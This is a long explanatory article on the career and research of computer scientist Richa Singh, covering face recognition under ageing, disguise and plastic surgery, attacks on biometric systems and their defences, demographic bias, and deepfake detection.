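# Richa Singh: career and research in biometrics, from West Virginia University to IIT Jodhpur

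## Who is Richa Singh, and what did she do at West Virginia University?

Richa Singh is an Indian computer scientist who works on biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by bodily or behavioural traits such as face, iris, fingerprint or voice. She is a professor of computer science and engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur. Her faculty profile, *Richa Singh*, also lists machine learning, pattern recognition, forensics and trusted AI among her fields. Her research on faces goes back to at least 2003. As a doctoral student at West Virginia University, she worked on the difficult problem of recognising people from photographs that are old, badly lit or taken from the side, or that show them in disguise.

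Her degree and posts, by date:

- 2008: doctorate in computer science, West Virginia University
- 2009: assistant professor, Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology, Delhi (IIIT-Delhi)
- 2015: associate professor, IIIT-Delhi
- 2019: full professor, IIIT-Delhi, and in the same year professor at IIT Jodhpur

IRINS, an Indian directory of researchers, lists the Jodhpur post as starting in 2020. A move around the turn of the year would explain the difference.

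### How a face recognition system goes wrong

At an automatic airport passport gate, a traveller lays her passport on the reader and looks into a camera. The gate compares the image stored in the passport with the one it has just taken to determine whether they show the same person. Using one comparison to check whether a person is who they claim to be is called verification. The stored image of a known person is the gallery image, and the new image is the probe.

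Identification is a harder task that uses the same components. The police might have a picture of an unknown man and a database of a million licence photographs. The software compares the probe, his picture, with every image in the gallery, the database, to find out who he is.

In both cases the software gives each comparison a match score and accepts the pair as a match if the score clears a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false matches but causes the system to reject more true ones. The false accept rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. At a rate of 0.01%, if 10,000 people each tried the gate with a stranger's passport, about one would get through. Verification accuracy is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that the system accepts, at a stated false accept rate. The false accept rate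 must be stated because a gate that opened for everybody would have a verification accuracy of 100%. At 99% accuracy, the gate turns away one in a hundred travellers using their own passports.

A false match rate of 0.01% is strict for checking someone's identity at a gate but loose for searching a database, because comparing one probe with a million strangers at that rate produces about a hundred false matches.

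The traveller's face is harder to match if her passport is nine years old, she now wears heavy glasses, sunlight falls across half her face, or she is looking down at her child. Each of these conditions is a covariate. Bhatt (2014), in *Emerging covariates of face recognition*, a thesis that Singh later co-supervised at IIIT-Delhi, defined a covariate more exactly as an effect that makes images of one person vary more, makes images of different people vary less, or does both. Deep shadow, for example, can make a woman look unlike her own passport photo and can also make two strangers look alike, so it can increase both kinds of error at once. Bhatt named pose, illumination, expression, ageing and disguise as the covariates that researchers had already studied at length. Singh's dissertation has algorithms for all of these except expression.

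### Two early papers

The software first has to find the face in the picture, a task called face detection. In 2003, Singh co-wrote a paper on detecting faces by skin colour with Mayank Vatsa, who has remained her closest collaborator. The paper lists her affiliation as IIT Kanpur. A program of this kind checks whether each pixel's colour is in the usual range for skin, then looks for clumps of such pixels that could be a face.

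How well a program detects faces by colour depends heavily on how it represents colour. The usual RGB scheme stores amounts of red, green and blue, so a shadow changes all three numbers. YCbCr and HSI store brightness separately, so a program can give more weight to hue than to the amount of light on the face. Singh and her co-authors compared detectors based on the three schemes, then combined them into a new one that located faces with 95.18% accuracy.

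That number measures how often the program found a face, not how accurately it verified whose face it was. Colour alone is also a weak cue, since hands and some wooden doors have similar colours. Combining the schemes adds no new information about the scene, because a program computes YCbCr and HSI from the same red, green and blue values. But the combination can let simple cut-offs separate skin colours more tightly than they could in one scheme.

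By 2005 Singh was working at West Virginia with Afzel Noore, her doctoral adviser, and her research had moved from finding faces to matching them. In *Performance Enhancement of 2D Face Recognition via Mosaicing*, Singh, Vatsa and colleagues (2005) addressed variation in pose. Their co-authors were Noore and Arun Ross, a biometrics researcher then on the West Virginia faculty. According to Ross's current faculty page at Michigan State University, *Arun Ross*, the paper won the Best Student Paper Award at an IEEE workshop on automatic identification in Buffalo that October.

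Changes in pose make faces harder to match because a turned head hides part of the face and brings another part into view. If the gallery holds only a frontal picture, half of what the camera sees in a near-profile probe has no counterpart in it. The obvious remedy is to store several gallery images of each person, one for each angle, but this requires more storage and more comparisons. If any one of those comparisons is enough to grant access, an impostor also gets several tries instead of one.

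Face mosaicing joins the views beforehand. When a person enrols, the system merges a frontal image and semi-profile images into one composite, much as a phone stitches overlapping snapshots into a panorama. The software aligns the side views with the front view so that shared features, such as the corner of an eye, coincide. It then blends the edges so that the seam does not look like a feature of the face. Flattening a round head unavoidably stretches parts of the image, so the composite differs from any photograph a camera could take. This does little harm if the matching program needs only the texture of the skin and features over a wider arc of the head. The method uses only ordinary photographs, without a three-dimensional model of the head.

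### The dissertation of 2008

Singh completed her doctorate in the autumn of 2008 with a dissertation titled *Mitigating the Effect of Covariates in Face Recognition*. Noore chaired the committee, and the US National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, funded the work. Singh noted that the face recognition systems of the time relied on cooperative people in controlled rooms, where an operator could set the lighting, pose and background. They did worse on the imperfect images produced in real use. She mostly addressed each cause of poor performance with a separate remedy.

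Over ten years of ageing, a face changes shape as well as texture, as the jaw fills out and the eyelids drop. A program that compares an old picture with a new one point by point ends up comparing places that no longer correspond. Singh's algorithm first registers the two images by warping the gallery image (the one on file) until its features line up with those of the probe (the one being checked), and then extracts the features for comparison. She presented transforming the gallery image with respect to the probe as a departure from the conventional method.

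Any scheme like this warps the gallery image towards the probe before establishing whether the two pictures show the same person, so it will also make some strangers look more alike. Testing whether the warping helps on balance requires comparing results with and without it at the same false accept rate.

Singh built a method for verifying faces changed by age or disguise. It compares regions of the face rather than relying on a single comparison of the whole face.

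1. The program divides the face into overlapping regions of different sizes. A large region can take in much of the face, a small one little more than a single feature.
2. It applies a set of filters to the image. They are Gabor filters, each of which responds to light and dark bands of a particular width and direction, such as the line of an eyebrow or the crease beside a mouth. The program keeps the phase of the response, which records where the bands lie, and phase changes much less than brightness does when the light gets stronger or weaker.
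3. A neural network, trained beforehand, turns the filter responses into features. Training produces a separate set of features for each region, since what distinguishes people around the eyes need not distinguish them at the chin.
4. The program compares each region of the gallery image with the same region of the probe. That gives one match score for each region.
5. It converts every score into a likelihood ratio: how common that score is among pairs of images of the same person, divided by how common it is among pairs of different people. If a certain score for the left eye turns up twenty times as often in same-person pairs, its ratio is 20. A ratio of 1 means the region has told the system nothing.
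6. Support vector machines combine the ratios into one decision. A support vector machine is a program that learns from labelled examples to draw a boundary between two classes, placing it so as to leave the widest possible gap on either side. Here the classes are "same person" and "different people".

Step 5 uses a ratio to put the regions on a common scale, because a raw score of 0.7 may be excellent for a forehead and mediocre for a mouth. Step 6 is necessary because the regions overlap. If they were independent evidence, the program could multiply the ratios together. But two regions that share half their pixels tend to agree whether they are right or wrong, and multiplication would count the shared half twice. A trained classifier can learn from examples how much weight to give overlapping regions. Combining several images, traits or match scores into one decision is called biometric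 fusion, and here the program combines scores.

The design should suit disguises because a false moustache spoils the regions that contain the upper lip but leaves those around the eyes unaffected. A method that reduces the whole face to one score can't separate the moustache from the rest of the face. But when a scarf, a hat and dark glasses cover most of the regions, the regional method has very little left to fuse.

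Singh tested the method on five collections of face images. One came from the University of Notre Dame, another was FG-Net, which has pictures of the same people at different ages, and the other three contained disguised faces.

To handle poor lighting, Singh worked one step earlier and changed the image itself. An ordinary camera records light reflected from the skin, so a lamp on one side leaves the other side of the face dark. A thermal infrared camera records heat that the skin gives off, so the lamp hardly affects the image. However, infrared images lack fine visible detail, and spectacle lenses block the heat from the eyes.

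Her algorithm merges a visible and an infrared image of the same face into one. A support vector machine learns the properties of both kinds of image at several resolutions and region sizes, then selects which information to take from each. For a half-shadowed face, it should ideally take more from the visible image on the bright side and more from the infrared image on the dark side. In experiments on paired images from the Equinox and Notre Dame collections, the fused images gave better recognition than existing algorithms did. However, the method needs an infrared camera as well as an ordinary one.

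**Pose.** The dissertation also includes the 2005 mosaicing work. Singh reported experiments on three databases in which the composites brought significant benefits for faces at common angles to the camera. The mosaic is built only once, at enrolment, whereas the program must repeat age registration for every comparison. The person must pose for the side views, which is practical at a passport office or a workplace but not when the system has only one old frontal photograph.

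**Keeping the classifier up to date.** The last part deals with changes in who the system must recognize, rather than in how faces look. A classifier's boundary between "same" and "different" depends on the people it was trained on, so it may no longer be in the best place after fifty new employees join. Retraining the classifier from scratch takes longer each time the list grows.

Singh designed a way to train a support vector machine online, meaning that the program adjusts its boundary as new people enrol. Support vector machines suit this because the boundary's position depends only on the examples closest to it, called support vectors. Deleting all the others would not move it. An updating program may therefore need to keep only a small part of the old data when it adds the new. The risk is that a discarded example may turn out to matter once new data shifts the boundary.

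She tested the scheme in a case study on a database of near-infrared face images, using two kinds of feature. One came from principal component analysis, which describes a face with a short list of numbers for the main ways faces vary. The other was C2, a set of texture features modelled on the early stages of human vision. The online classifier significantly improved verification accuracy and cut computing time.

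## What did she and Mayank Vatsa build at IIIT-Delhi?

Singh joined IIIT-Delhi in March 2009, a few months after finishing her doctorate, and, according to IRINS, left in November 2019. She started as an assistant professor and became a full professor only in her final year.

Her first course, in the autumn of 2009, was probability and statistics. According to her IIT Jodhpur home page, she then taught pattern recognition every spring from 2010 to 2015, and machine learning in most of those years. She taught advanced biometrics, the course closest to her research, only in 2011 and 2012. She also held the Kusum and Mohandas Pai Faculty Research Fellowship at IIIT-Delhi.

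She kept her ties to West Virginia University, where by 2017 she and Vatsa, both associate professors in Delhi, were also adjunct associate professors. Students travelled between the two universities as well. According to a West Virginia University news item that October, *WVU engineering students win best poster awards at prestigious international biometrics conference*, two IIIT-Delhi students, Shruti Nagpal and Maneet Singh, were visiting scholars in the laboratory of Afzel Noore, her former adviser. They won a prize for a paper on predicting gender and ethnicity from iris images. Two of Noore's own doctoral students won another, and Richa Singh and Vatsa had worked on both papers.

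### A shared group and a shared record

In Delhi, Singh and Vatsa ran the Image Analysis and Biometrics group and supervised research students together. The group mainly studied faces, but IIIT-Delhi's list of its papers also includes work on fingerprints left on surfaces, irises behind cosmetic contact lenses, the irises of people who had drunk alcohol, newborns' faces and masses in mammograms. Late in the decade the group began studying adversarial attacks on face recognition, which became a large part of Singh's work in Jodhpur.

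Singh wrote nearly all of her publications with Vatsa. Her page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Richa Singh 0001*, listed 227 records dated 2009 to 2019 when it was updated in October 2024. Vatsa is a co-author on 222 of them, or 98%. (A preprint and its published version count as two records.) The five exceptions are two short papers on university teaching and admissions, the introduction to a special issue of a journal, and a survey of biometric fusion that appears twice. Over her whole career, he is a co-author on 390 of 401 records.

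Joint papers rarely show who contributed what. The order of names helps a little, since the first author in this field has usually done most of the work and supervisors customarily come last. Singh is the first author of the group's 2009 and 2010 papers on plastic surgery, so she probably led that project. From 2011 to 2019, however, she is listed first on only two records, the admissions paper and the special-issue introduction. Students were usually listed first, followed by the two supervisors in either order.

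In 2013 the group's list also had a solo chapter by each of them, accepted for the same book. Hers was about faces changed by ageing and disguise, and his was about fingerprints. That suggests they had somewhat different specialities, but it doesn't show who conceived or designed any particular experiment.

### The face databases

To show that an algorithm can tell look-alikes apart, a researcher needs photographs of look-alikes, and other laboratories need the same photographs to check the result. The group collected such sets and shared them. Those on the IIIT-Delhi database page include:

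- **Look-alikes:** 50 well-known people, with five pictures of each and five of people who resemble them
- **Ageing and weight:** 110 well-known people, with at least ten pictures each, spanning 24.3 years per person on average
- **Depth:** 4,605 images of 106 people from a Microsoft Kinect, a camera that records how far away each point is as well as its colour
- **Disguise:** 75 people, in visible light and in thermal infrared

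For several of the sets, a faculty member rather than a student had to sign a licence that allowed research and teaching but no commercial use.

### Plastic surgery

The most widely used set, and the most criticised, came from the plastic surgery project. Surgery can reshape the features that recognition software relies on, and the change can't be removed like a disguise. Himanshu Bhatt, then a student of Singh and Vatsa, warned in his report *Covariates of Face Recognition* (2015) that a fugitive could have surgery to avoid recognition, and that a patient could come out looking like somebody else, whether on purpose or not. He also pointed out that surgery changes a face suddenly and usually makes it look younger, so a program that models gradual ageing is of little use.

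Singh, Vatsa and Noore began with a pilot study of 506 people, *Effect of plastic surgery on face recognition* (2009). They found that existing algorithms performed poorly at matching photographs from before and after surgery. *Plastic Surgery*, a 2020 re-examination of the question by Rathgeb, Dogan and colleagues, reports that one of those algorithms, GNN, had a verification accuracy of 34.1% at a false accept rate of 0.1%. At that setting, GNN would fail to match about two out of three patients to their old photographs.

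Singh, Vatsa, Bhatt, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2010) published the full study, *Plastic surgery*, a year later. They assembled 1,800 photographs of 900 people, each photographed once before surgery and once after. Of these, 519 people had local surgery, which alters one part of the face, such as the nose or eyelids, and 381 had global surgery, which alters the whole face. There were 308 facelifts but only 32 cases of dermabrasion, which removes the outer layer of skin.

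The group tested six algorithms, which Nappi, Ricciardi and Tistarelli (2016), in *Deceiving faces*, list in their survey of the subject:

1. Principal component analysis, which Singh had used in her dissertation, reduces the whole face to a short list of numbers.
2. Fisher discriminant analysis also produces a short list, but it picks numbers that differ a lot between people and little between photographs of one person.
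3. Local feature analysis describes parts of the face separately.
4. Circular local binary patterns compare each pixel with a ring of its neighbours, record which neighbours are brighter, and count how often each pattern occurs.
5. SURF, short for "speeded up robust features", finds distinctive points and describes the changes from light to dark around them.
6. GNN passes the output of Gabor filters to a neural network, as her dissertation method did.

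Singh and her co-authors measured rank-1 accuracy, the share of probes for which the software ranks the right person first. GNN's accuracy was 84.1% for faces without surgery and 54.2% for faces after surgery. They concluded that the algorithms of the time could not identify people acceptably after surgery.

The fall of 30 percentage points doesn't cleanly measure the effect of surgery, because the 84.1% comes from different people. A proper baseline would need two photographs of each patient from before the operation, but the websites the group used had only before-and-after pairs. Aggarwal, Biswas and colleagues (2012), who worked with the same pictures, noted that the two photographs in a pair also differ in camera and conditions. Some of the fall must therefore come from ordinary differences between photographs, but these images alone aren't enough to work out how much.

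According to the IIIT-Delhi page, some patients appear on several websites under different kinds of surgery, so the database may also count one person as two. If the software matches a patient to their other entry, the test marks a correct match as an error. The group published a list of the duplicates it had found and asked users to report more.

Other researchers used the set anyway because they had little choice. In 2016 Nappi and colleagues described it as the only public collection of its kind. Rathgeb and colleagues list ten later studies, nine of which used it. They report rank-1 accuracy on these photographs reaching 87.4% in 2012 and 95.3% in 2015, and 91.75% for a 2018 method from Singh's group. The comparison is rough because the studies didn't all train their software on the same data. Since nearly the whole field depended on this collection, any fault in it affected nearly every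 result.

### Does surgery still matter?

By 2020 deep learning had replaced the kinds of methods Singh had tested. Deep-learning systems are neural networks with many layers that learn which features tell people apart from a very large number of examples. Rathgeb and colleagues asked whether surgery still hindered these systems.

Rathgeb and colleagues had several complaints about the IIIT-Delhi database. Some pictures were of low quality. Two earlier users, Raghavender Jillela and Arun Ross (Singh's co-author on the mosaicing paper), had found duplicates, along with differences in pose and in the distance between the eyes. The operations were unevenly represented, and some, such as ear surgery, hardly matter to face recognition. Rathgeb and colleagues accepted that poor pictures are normal in real use, but objected that they hide the effect of the surgery itself.

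For copyright reasons, the group had released a list of web links instead of the photographs, and by 2020 most of the links no longer worked. Singh and Vatsa's laboratory, by then in Jodhpur, supplied copies cropped to 100 by 100 pixels.

Rathgeb and colleagues built a new set of 638 people, with before-and-after pictures close to passport standard: facing the camera, with a neutral expression and enough detail. It covers operations on the eyebrows, eyelids, nose and facial bones, as well as facelifts. For comparison they chose 900 people without surgery from two older public collections. They then ran two deep-learning systems, the commercial FaceVACS and the open-source ArcFace, on all three sets. The rank-1 accuracies were:

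| Photographs | FaceVACS | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| No surgery | 99.89% | 99.0% |
| New surgery set | 100% | 99.84% |
| IIIT-Delhi surgery set | 99.16% | 99.51% |

The last row matters most for the 2010 study. Accuracy had risen from 54.2% to over 99%, even though the later test used small crops of the same photographs. Neither system was designed specifically to handle surgery. The poor results of 2010 therefore had much more to do with the algorithms than with the operations or the faults in the database.

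The verification results were similar. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, FaceVACS accepted every before-and-after pair. ArcFace wrongly rejected 0.31% of the pairs in the new set, or two people out of 638.

Surgery still lowered match scores, however. ArcFace's average score for two pictures of the same person was 0.726 without surgery and 0.580 in the new surgery set. Pairs of strangers averaged 0.195, and the threshold for a match was 0.36, so the average after surgery was still well above the threshold. Bad lighting or a turned head could reduce that margin, and Rathgeb and colleagues left the combined effect of these conditions and surgery for further research.

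Operations on the facial bones lowered the scores most, followed by operations on the eyebrows, but together they make up less than a tenth of facial surgery. Surgeons often operate on the bones to make a face more feminine. For one such patient, the score fell towards the range for strangers, and FaceVACS changed its estimate of the person's sex from male to female.

There was also an ethical problem because, as Bhatt acknowledged, an operation is part of a person's medical history, which the law protects. Sharing links instead of pictures dealt with copyright but did little to protect the patients' privacy.

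### What Himanshu Bhatt added

Bhatt, a co-author of the 2010 paper, wrote his 2014 doctoral thesis on what he called emerging covariates: surgery, forensic sketches, low resolution and video. Singh's dissertation had dealt with older problems such as pose and ageing. Bhatt's advisers were Singh, Vatsa, Noore and Nalini Ratha, who brought an industry perspective. The thesis won two Indian awards for doctoral work that year, one of them from the national academy of engineering.

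His method for recognizing faces after surgery built on the idea behind Singh's regional matching, that an operation or a disguise may alter some parts of a face but not others.

1. The program makes 40 overlapping images from each face. Six show the whole face at different levels of detail, 18 are horizontal or vertical strips, and 16 are small areas such as the region around one eye.
2. It has two ways of describing each piece. One counts patterns of light and dark pixels, and the other describes the directions of edges around sampled points.
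3. A genetic algorithm decides which description to use for each piece and how much weight to give that piece. It starts with many different combinations of choices, keeps those that work best on training faces, mixes them to make new combinations, and repeats.

The method reached a rank-1 accuracy of 87.3% on the surgery database, according to figures that Rathgeb and colleagues collected. Singh's program had also learned how to combine regions, but it used the same kind of feature for every region, while Bhatt's could use edges for the nose and pixel patterns for the cheek if that worked better.

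Forensic sketches, which an artist draws from a witness's description, are harder still to match because the witness may misremember and the artist may exaggerate. Researchers had mostly tested their software on "viewed" sketches, which an artist makes while looking at a photograph. Bhatt put the best rank-1 accuracy at about 99% for viewed sketches and only about 16% for forensic ones. That gap overstates the difference between the two kinds of sketch, because searching a larger gallery would be harder even with a perfect sketch. The tests on viewed sketches that he tabulated used galleries of 300 photographs or fewer, while the forensic test searched 10,100 photographs for the people in 49 sketches.

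The group added a type of sketch between viewed and forensic ones, which it called semi-forensic. The artist draws it from memory after seeing a photograph, so it contains errors of memory but none from a witness's description. Bhatt trained his algorithm on viewed or semi-forensic sketches and tested it on forensic ones. The algorithm describes small areas of the face by how strongly each pixel stands out from its neighbours, then learns how much weight to give each area.

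The usual problem with surveillance cameras is low resolution, and a face may be only a few dozen pixels wide. The software has to match that face against a sharp gallery photograph. Labelled examples are also scarce, because someone has to identify the person in each blurred picture. Bhatt first trained the software on sharp images, then had it assign provisional names to unlabelled blurred ones and learn from those, though it could also learn its own mistakes this way. He tested the approach on artificially blurred images and three surveillance-quality databases, and reported that it did better than the alternatives.

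Video has almost the reverse problem of too many images. A short clip may have hundreds of frames of one person, some sharp and some useless. Bhatt's program compares the frames with a large fixed collection of still faces and ranks those faces by similarity. It merges the rankings from many frames into one list, which serves as the video's signature. If two clips produce similar lists, they probably show the same person, even if no frame in one closely resembles any frame in the other.

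### Disguised Faces in the Wild

Near the end of her time in Delhi, Singh returned to research on disguise, on a far larger scale than in her doctoral work. One of her early disguise datasets had 25 people, who make only 300 pairs of strangers. A system with a false accept rate of 0.1% wrongly accepts one such pair in 1,000, so a test that small would most likely record no false matches, whether the true rate was 0.1% or half that. Taking more pictures of the same people helps less than it seems to, because two strangers who look alike will look alike in most of their pictures.

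In 2018 Singh, Vatsa and four colleagues presented Disguised Faces in the Wild, a collection of more than 11,000 images of 1,000 people. "In the wild" means the pictures come from the internet rather than a studio, so the disguises are ones people really wore, and the lighting and cameras vary.

The collection also contains impersonators, people who look like someone else in the set, deliberately or by chance, so it can be used to test for two opposite failures. The software may fail to match a man in a false beard and dark glasses to his own photograph, which lowers verification accuracy. It may also match an impersonator to somebody else's photograph, which raises the false accept rate. A set that contains only people hiding their own faces can measure the first failure well, but it has no deliberate imitations for the software to reject. Lowering the match threshold to recognize more disguised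 people would therefore look like an improvement on such a set, even though it might also cause the software to accept more impersonators.

The realism makes failed matches hard to explain, the same problem that Rathgeb and colleagues later identified in the surgery database. When a disguised face fails to match, the cause may be the beard, the shadow, or the angle of the head. These causes are easier to separate in studio photos taken with one camera and the same lighting than in a collection from the internet. Singh and Vatsa published a longer study of the collection in a journal in 2019, and dblp also lists a second edition, *Disguised Faces in the Wild 2019*, from a workshop that year.

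## What has she worked on at IIT Jodhpur?

Singh moved to Jodhpur at the end of 2019. The last course she lists at IIIT-Delhi ran in spring 2019, and by spring 2020 she was teaching Dependable Artificial Intelligence at IIT Jodhpur. Her home page there, which dates from about 2021, gives her title as professor and head of the computer science department. Her newer profile lists her only as professor, so her term as head has probably ended. Neither page gives the dates of that term.

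The profile is undated but comes from 2025 or later. By then she had received more than 56 crore (560 million) rupees in outside grants, probably including some she shared with Vatsa. She had supervised 14 doctoral students who had graduated and was supervising another 14.

### From difficult faces to dependable systems

In Delhi, Singh had mostly studied conditions, such as ageing and bad light, that make it harder to match images of the same person. A system that handles those conditions well may still accept someone wearing a mask of another person's face, or make more mistakes with one group of people than with another. At about the time of her move, Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) surveyed both problems in *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias*, sorting the threats into physical attacks, digital attacks and bias.

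A physical attack changes the face before the camera takes its picture. One kind is the presentation attack, or spoofing, in which someone tries to fool a biometric sensor with a photograph, mask or other imitation. A printed photograph is cheap, but it loses skin texture, and a detector can check for that loss. Silicone masks are harder to detect. Singh's group collected 130 videos of bare faces and of people in such masks, and its detector made fewer errors on them than earlier detectors did. The group also filmed masks in visible light, near infrared and thermal infrared. The masks were easiest to detect in the thermal images, presumably because a mask changes the pattern of heat from the face.

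These detectors' main weakness was that they could work perfectly on the kinds of attack in their training data and fail on a new kind. The detectors themselves could also be attacked. In 2019 the group trained a network to make the features of a fake face resemble those of a real one, which made the detector accept the fake.

Singh and her co-authors also counted disguise and plastic surgery, which she had studied earlier, as physical attacks. In the 2019 Disguised Faces competition, the systems accepted fewer than 10% of true matches when allowed no false matches. On photographs from before and after surgery, deep-learning systems had a verification accuracy of about 50% at a false accept rate of 0.01%. Rathgeb and colleagues got nearly perfect results the same year, but they used cleaner photographs and a false accept rate ten times as high.

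A digital attack changes the image after the camera has taken it. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image that causes a neural network to make a mistake. The change can be too faint for a person to notice, because it only has to affect the network's calculations. The group had found several commercial and deep-learning face recognition systems vulnerable to such attacks. A perturbation disturbs some of a network's internal feature maps more than others, so the group's defence program looks for the disturbance, switches off the worst-affected maps and matches the face with the rest.

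Other digital attacks need no knowledge of neural networks. Morphing blends two people's faces into one picture, so that both may be able to use the same passport. The group made morphs of 129 people with Snapchat and found that both a commercial face recognition system and the iPhone's face unlock were vulnerable to them. In another experiment, blending faces or replacing the eye region cut the performance of two recognition networks by at least 30%. Even retouching of the kind common in fashion photographs lowered a commercial system's accuracy by up to 25%.

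One of the group's proposed defences stores the layers of a network as linked blocks, as in a blockchain, so that the system can detect tampering with any layer. An attacker who alters only the photograph leaves the network unchanged, so Singh and colleagues went too far in describing the result as resilient to any kind of tampering.

### Bias and trust

Demographic bias is a difference in a system's error rates between groups of people. The survey's best-known example is a test in which Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to police photographs. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but almost 40% of the false matches.

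The group's own work pointed to training data as one cause. In 2019 the researchers found that deep-learning systems were less accurate on people whose race or age was different from those in the training data, much as people often find faces of their own race easier to tell apart. Singh and her co-authors noted that few researchers had studied bias in face recognition itself. Much of the better-known work dealt instead with guessing a person's gender from a photograph.

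They called for stronger defences, ways to measure a system's robustness, and new databases that would expose its weak points. The survey included no new experiments, and much of its evidence came from the group's earlier papers.

In *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a proposal for a conference tutorial, Singh, Vatsa and Ratha went beyond bias and adversarial attacks to cover explainability, privacy and security, and the disclosure of where a model and its training data came from. They also wanted AI systems to be "decent", meaning that the systems should follow the social manners people expect of one another.

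They adapted the Turing test to judge decency. An evaluator asks a question without knowing whether a decent person or a machine will answer, then judges whether the answer is correct and whether it is decent. The machine passes if the evaluator can't reliably tell its answers from the person's. Each evaluator decides what decency means, so two evaluators may disagree. They reported no trial of the test in the proposal, and listed how to measure trustworthiness and decency as an open question.

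Singh and Vatsa also won two grants for this research, according to IIT Jodhpur. Facebook funded a project on reducing bias in face recognition across India's regions, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology funded one on detecting spoofing and digital attacks. The regional project follows naturally from the 2019 finding, because a network trained on few faces from one part of the country may be less accurate there, even if its average accuracy for India is high.

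### Deepfakes and the 2024 election

In a September interview with ACM (2025), a professional society for computing, Singh said that generative AI both helps and endangers biometrics. It can supply artificial training images of rare conditions or of groups that a dataset lacks. It can also produce deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, recordings and videos), and someone may use a cloned voice or face to get past a biometric check. She proposed defences including checking several traits at once, testing whether a live person is present, and training detectors on strong fakes.

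*ILLUSION* (Thakral, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well that last defence works. Singh is the final author, and Kartik Thakral was a doctoral student of hers and Vatsa's, according to IIT Jodhpur's *Student Achievements*. The team built a collection of 1,376,371 images, recordings and videos, about 90% of them fakes made with 28 generation methods. One part contains face and voice swaps based on 200 people, balanced by sex and skin tone. Another contains wholly synthetic pictures, videos and music. The researchers then trained existing detectors on one kind of fake and tested them on others.

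DSP-FWA, a detector designed to find traces of the warping that face swaps leave, had these accuracies on images and video frames:

| Training data | Face swaps | Synthetic media | Commercial and viral fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swaps | 98.4% | 42.8% | 21.4% |
| Synthetic media | 49.8% | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| Both | 97.2% | 99.2% | 86.3% |

The detector trained on synthetic media scored 49.8% by calling nearly everything real, and it caught only 0.1% of the face swaps. Training on both kinds solved that problem but did not reliably help with the fakes in the last column. Two of the other three detectors did slightly worse on those fakes when trained on both kinds than when trained on synthetic media alone.

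Thakral and colleagues presented the last column as a test of real-world performance, but they made 21,000 of its 21,024 items themselves with two commercial image generators. The other 24 were videos that had circulated on social media. The column contains no genuine pictures, so a detector that called everything fake would score 100%. One of the four detectors scored 99.1%, largely for that reason.

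Language was another difficulty. No audio detector did better than guessing on the 4,160 real and fake clips the team collected in languages including Hindi, Tamil, Kannada and Punjabi. *IndicFake Meets SAFARI-LLM* (Ranjan, Vatsa and Singh, 2025) addressed the shortage of Indian training data with a collection of fake speech. The collection has 4.2 million samples in 18 Indian languages, according to the paper's project page.

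According to ACM, the group helped Indian newsrooms check suspected deepfakes during India's 2024 general election. IIT Jodhpur goes further and credits Singh's detection systems with helping to prevent the spread of misinformation. Neither names the newsrooms or gives the number of clips the group checked or the share it judged correctly. The Google News Initiative, Google's programme for journalism, gave Vatsa its Shakti Mentor Award that year, which offers some indirect outside support but doesn't show how well the software worked. Newsrooms in an election are likely to receive the same kind of unfamiliar fakes that defeated the detectors in *ILLUSION*, but those were other researchers' detectors, so their scores don't measure the accuracy of the group's own system.

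### Injured faces and the Balasore accident

The other reported use followed a crash involving three trains on 2 June 2023 in Balasore, in the eastern state of Odisha. The accident killed 288 people, and 83 bodies were still unclaimed five days later, according to The Tribune's *Balasore tragedy*.

Singh's group had already worked on this kind of problem. In *Recognizing Injured Faces via SCIFI Loss*, Majumdar, Chhabra and colleagues (2021) proposed using face recognition to quickly identify people hurt or killed in accidents, alongside slower methods such as DNA and dental records. In her interview, Singh described training a program to rely on the parts of a damaged or covered face that remain informative.

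IIT Jodhpur calls her technology instrumental in identifying the Balasore victims. ACM's short biography beneath the interview describes its use more modestly. Neither source gives a number of victims or names the authority that ran the software.

Press reports from the time include numbers, but these are for a government system. Officials used Sanchar Saathi, the telecom ministry's portal for tracing lost phones and checking which SIM cards are in a person's name. Deccan Herald reported that the portal used photographs of the dead to find their phone numbers and their records in Aadhaar, the national identity scheme. Officials could then contact the families, though they admitted that many bodies were beyond recognition.

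A ministry source told the news agency ANI, in a story that ThePrint carried, that the technology had identified 64 of more than 100 unclaimed bodies. Deccan Herald put the number identified at around 50. It isn't clear from these reports whether Singh's group contributed to this effort or worked separately, so neither number can be counted as a result of her software.

*Beyond shadows and light* (Chiranjeev, Dosi and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Singh co-wrote, later used the accident as a case study of how current algorithms perform in such conditions. It also introduced a dataset of injured faces, some from the web and some artificial. Overall, the survey is more cautious than the institute's publicity, concluding that humanitarian work still makes little use of face recognition and that the task needs specialised models.

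### Reducing bias without knowing who is who

Developers who want a program to work equally well for men and women normally start by labelling the training pictures by gender, but sometimes the labels don't exist or the law prevents their use. In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce bias without these labels. Singh is the corresponding author.

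The task was to predict visible attributes, such as whether a person has black hair or is wearing a necktie. The method assumes that some of the labeled attributes, such as sideburns, are related to gender or age and can partly substitute for them.

1. The program first learns to predict one attribute, say neckties, in the usual way.
2. It checks how its accuracy varies with each of the other attributes, and picks the one with the largest difference. It can add a second, which must be statistically independent of the first.
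3. It splits the pictures by every combination of these attributes. One extra attribute gives four groups and two give eight.
4. It trains a network to pull pictures in the same group together and push the groups apart, then uses that network to predict neckties.

On CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, a model with ordinary training detected neckties with 82.0% accuracy for men and 99.9% for women. The new method with two extra attributes raised the figure for men to 91.5% and left the women's unchanged. The gap fell from 18.0 percentage points to 8.4, slightly below the 8.6 the researchers got when they used gender labels.

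However, the ordinary program was a very weak starting point. It probably did little more than label every picture "no necktie", which is right for nearly all women and wrong for every man in a tie. A rival method had exactly the same accuracies as the ordinary program for neckties and two other attributes, which would be a strange coincidence if both had learned the task. The researchers reported such a failure with hair on a second collection, LFWA, where the ordinary program labelled all 6,880 test pictures "no fringe". Part of the reduction in bias therefore came from getting the program to do the task at all. The extra attributes did help, since the same training without them left larger gaps.

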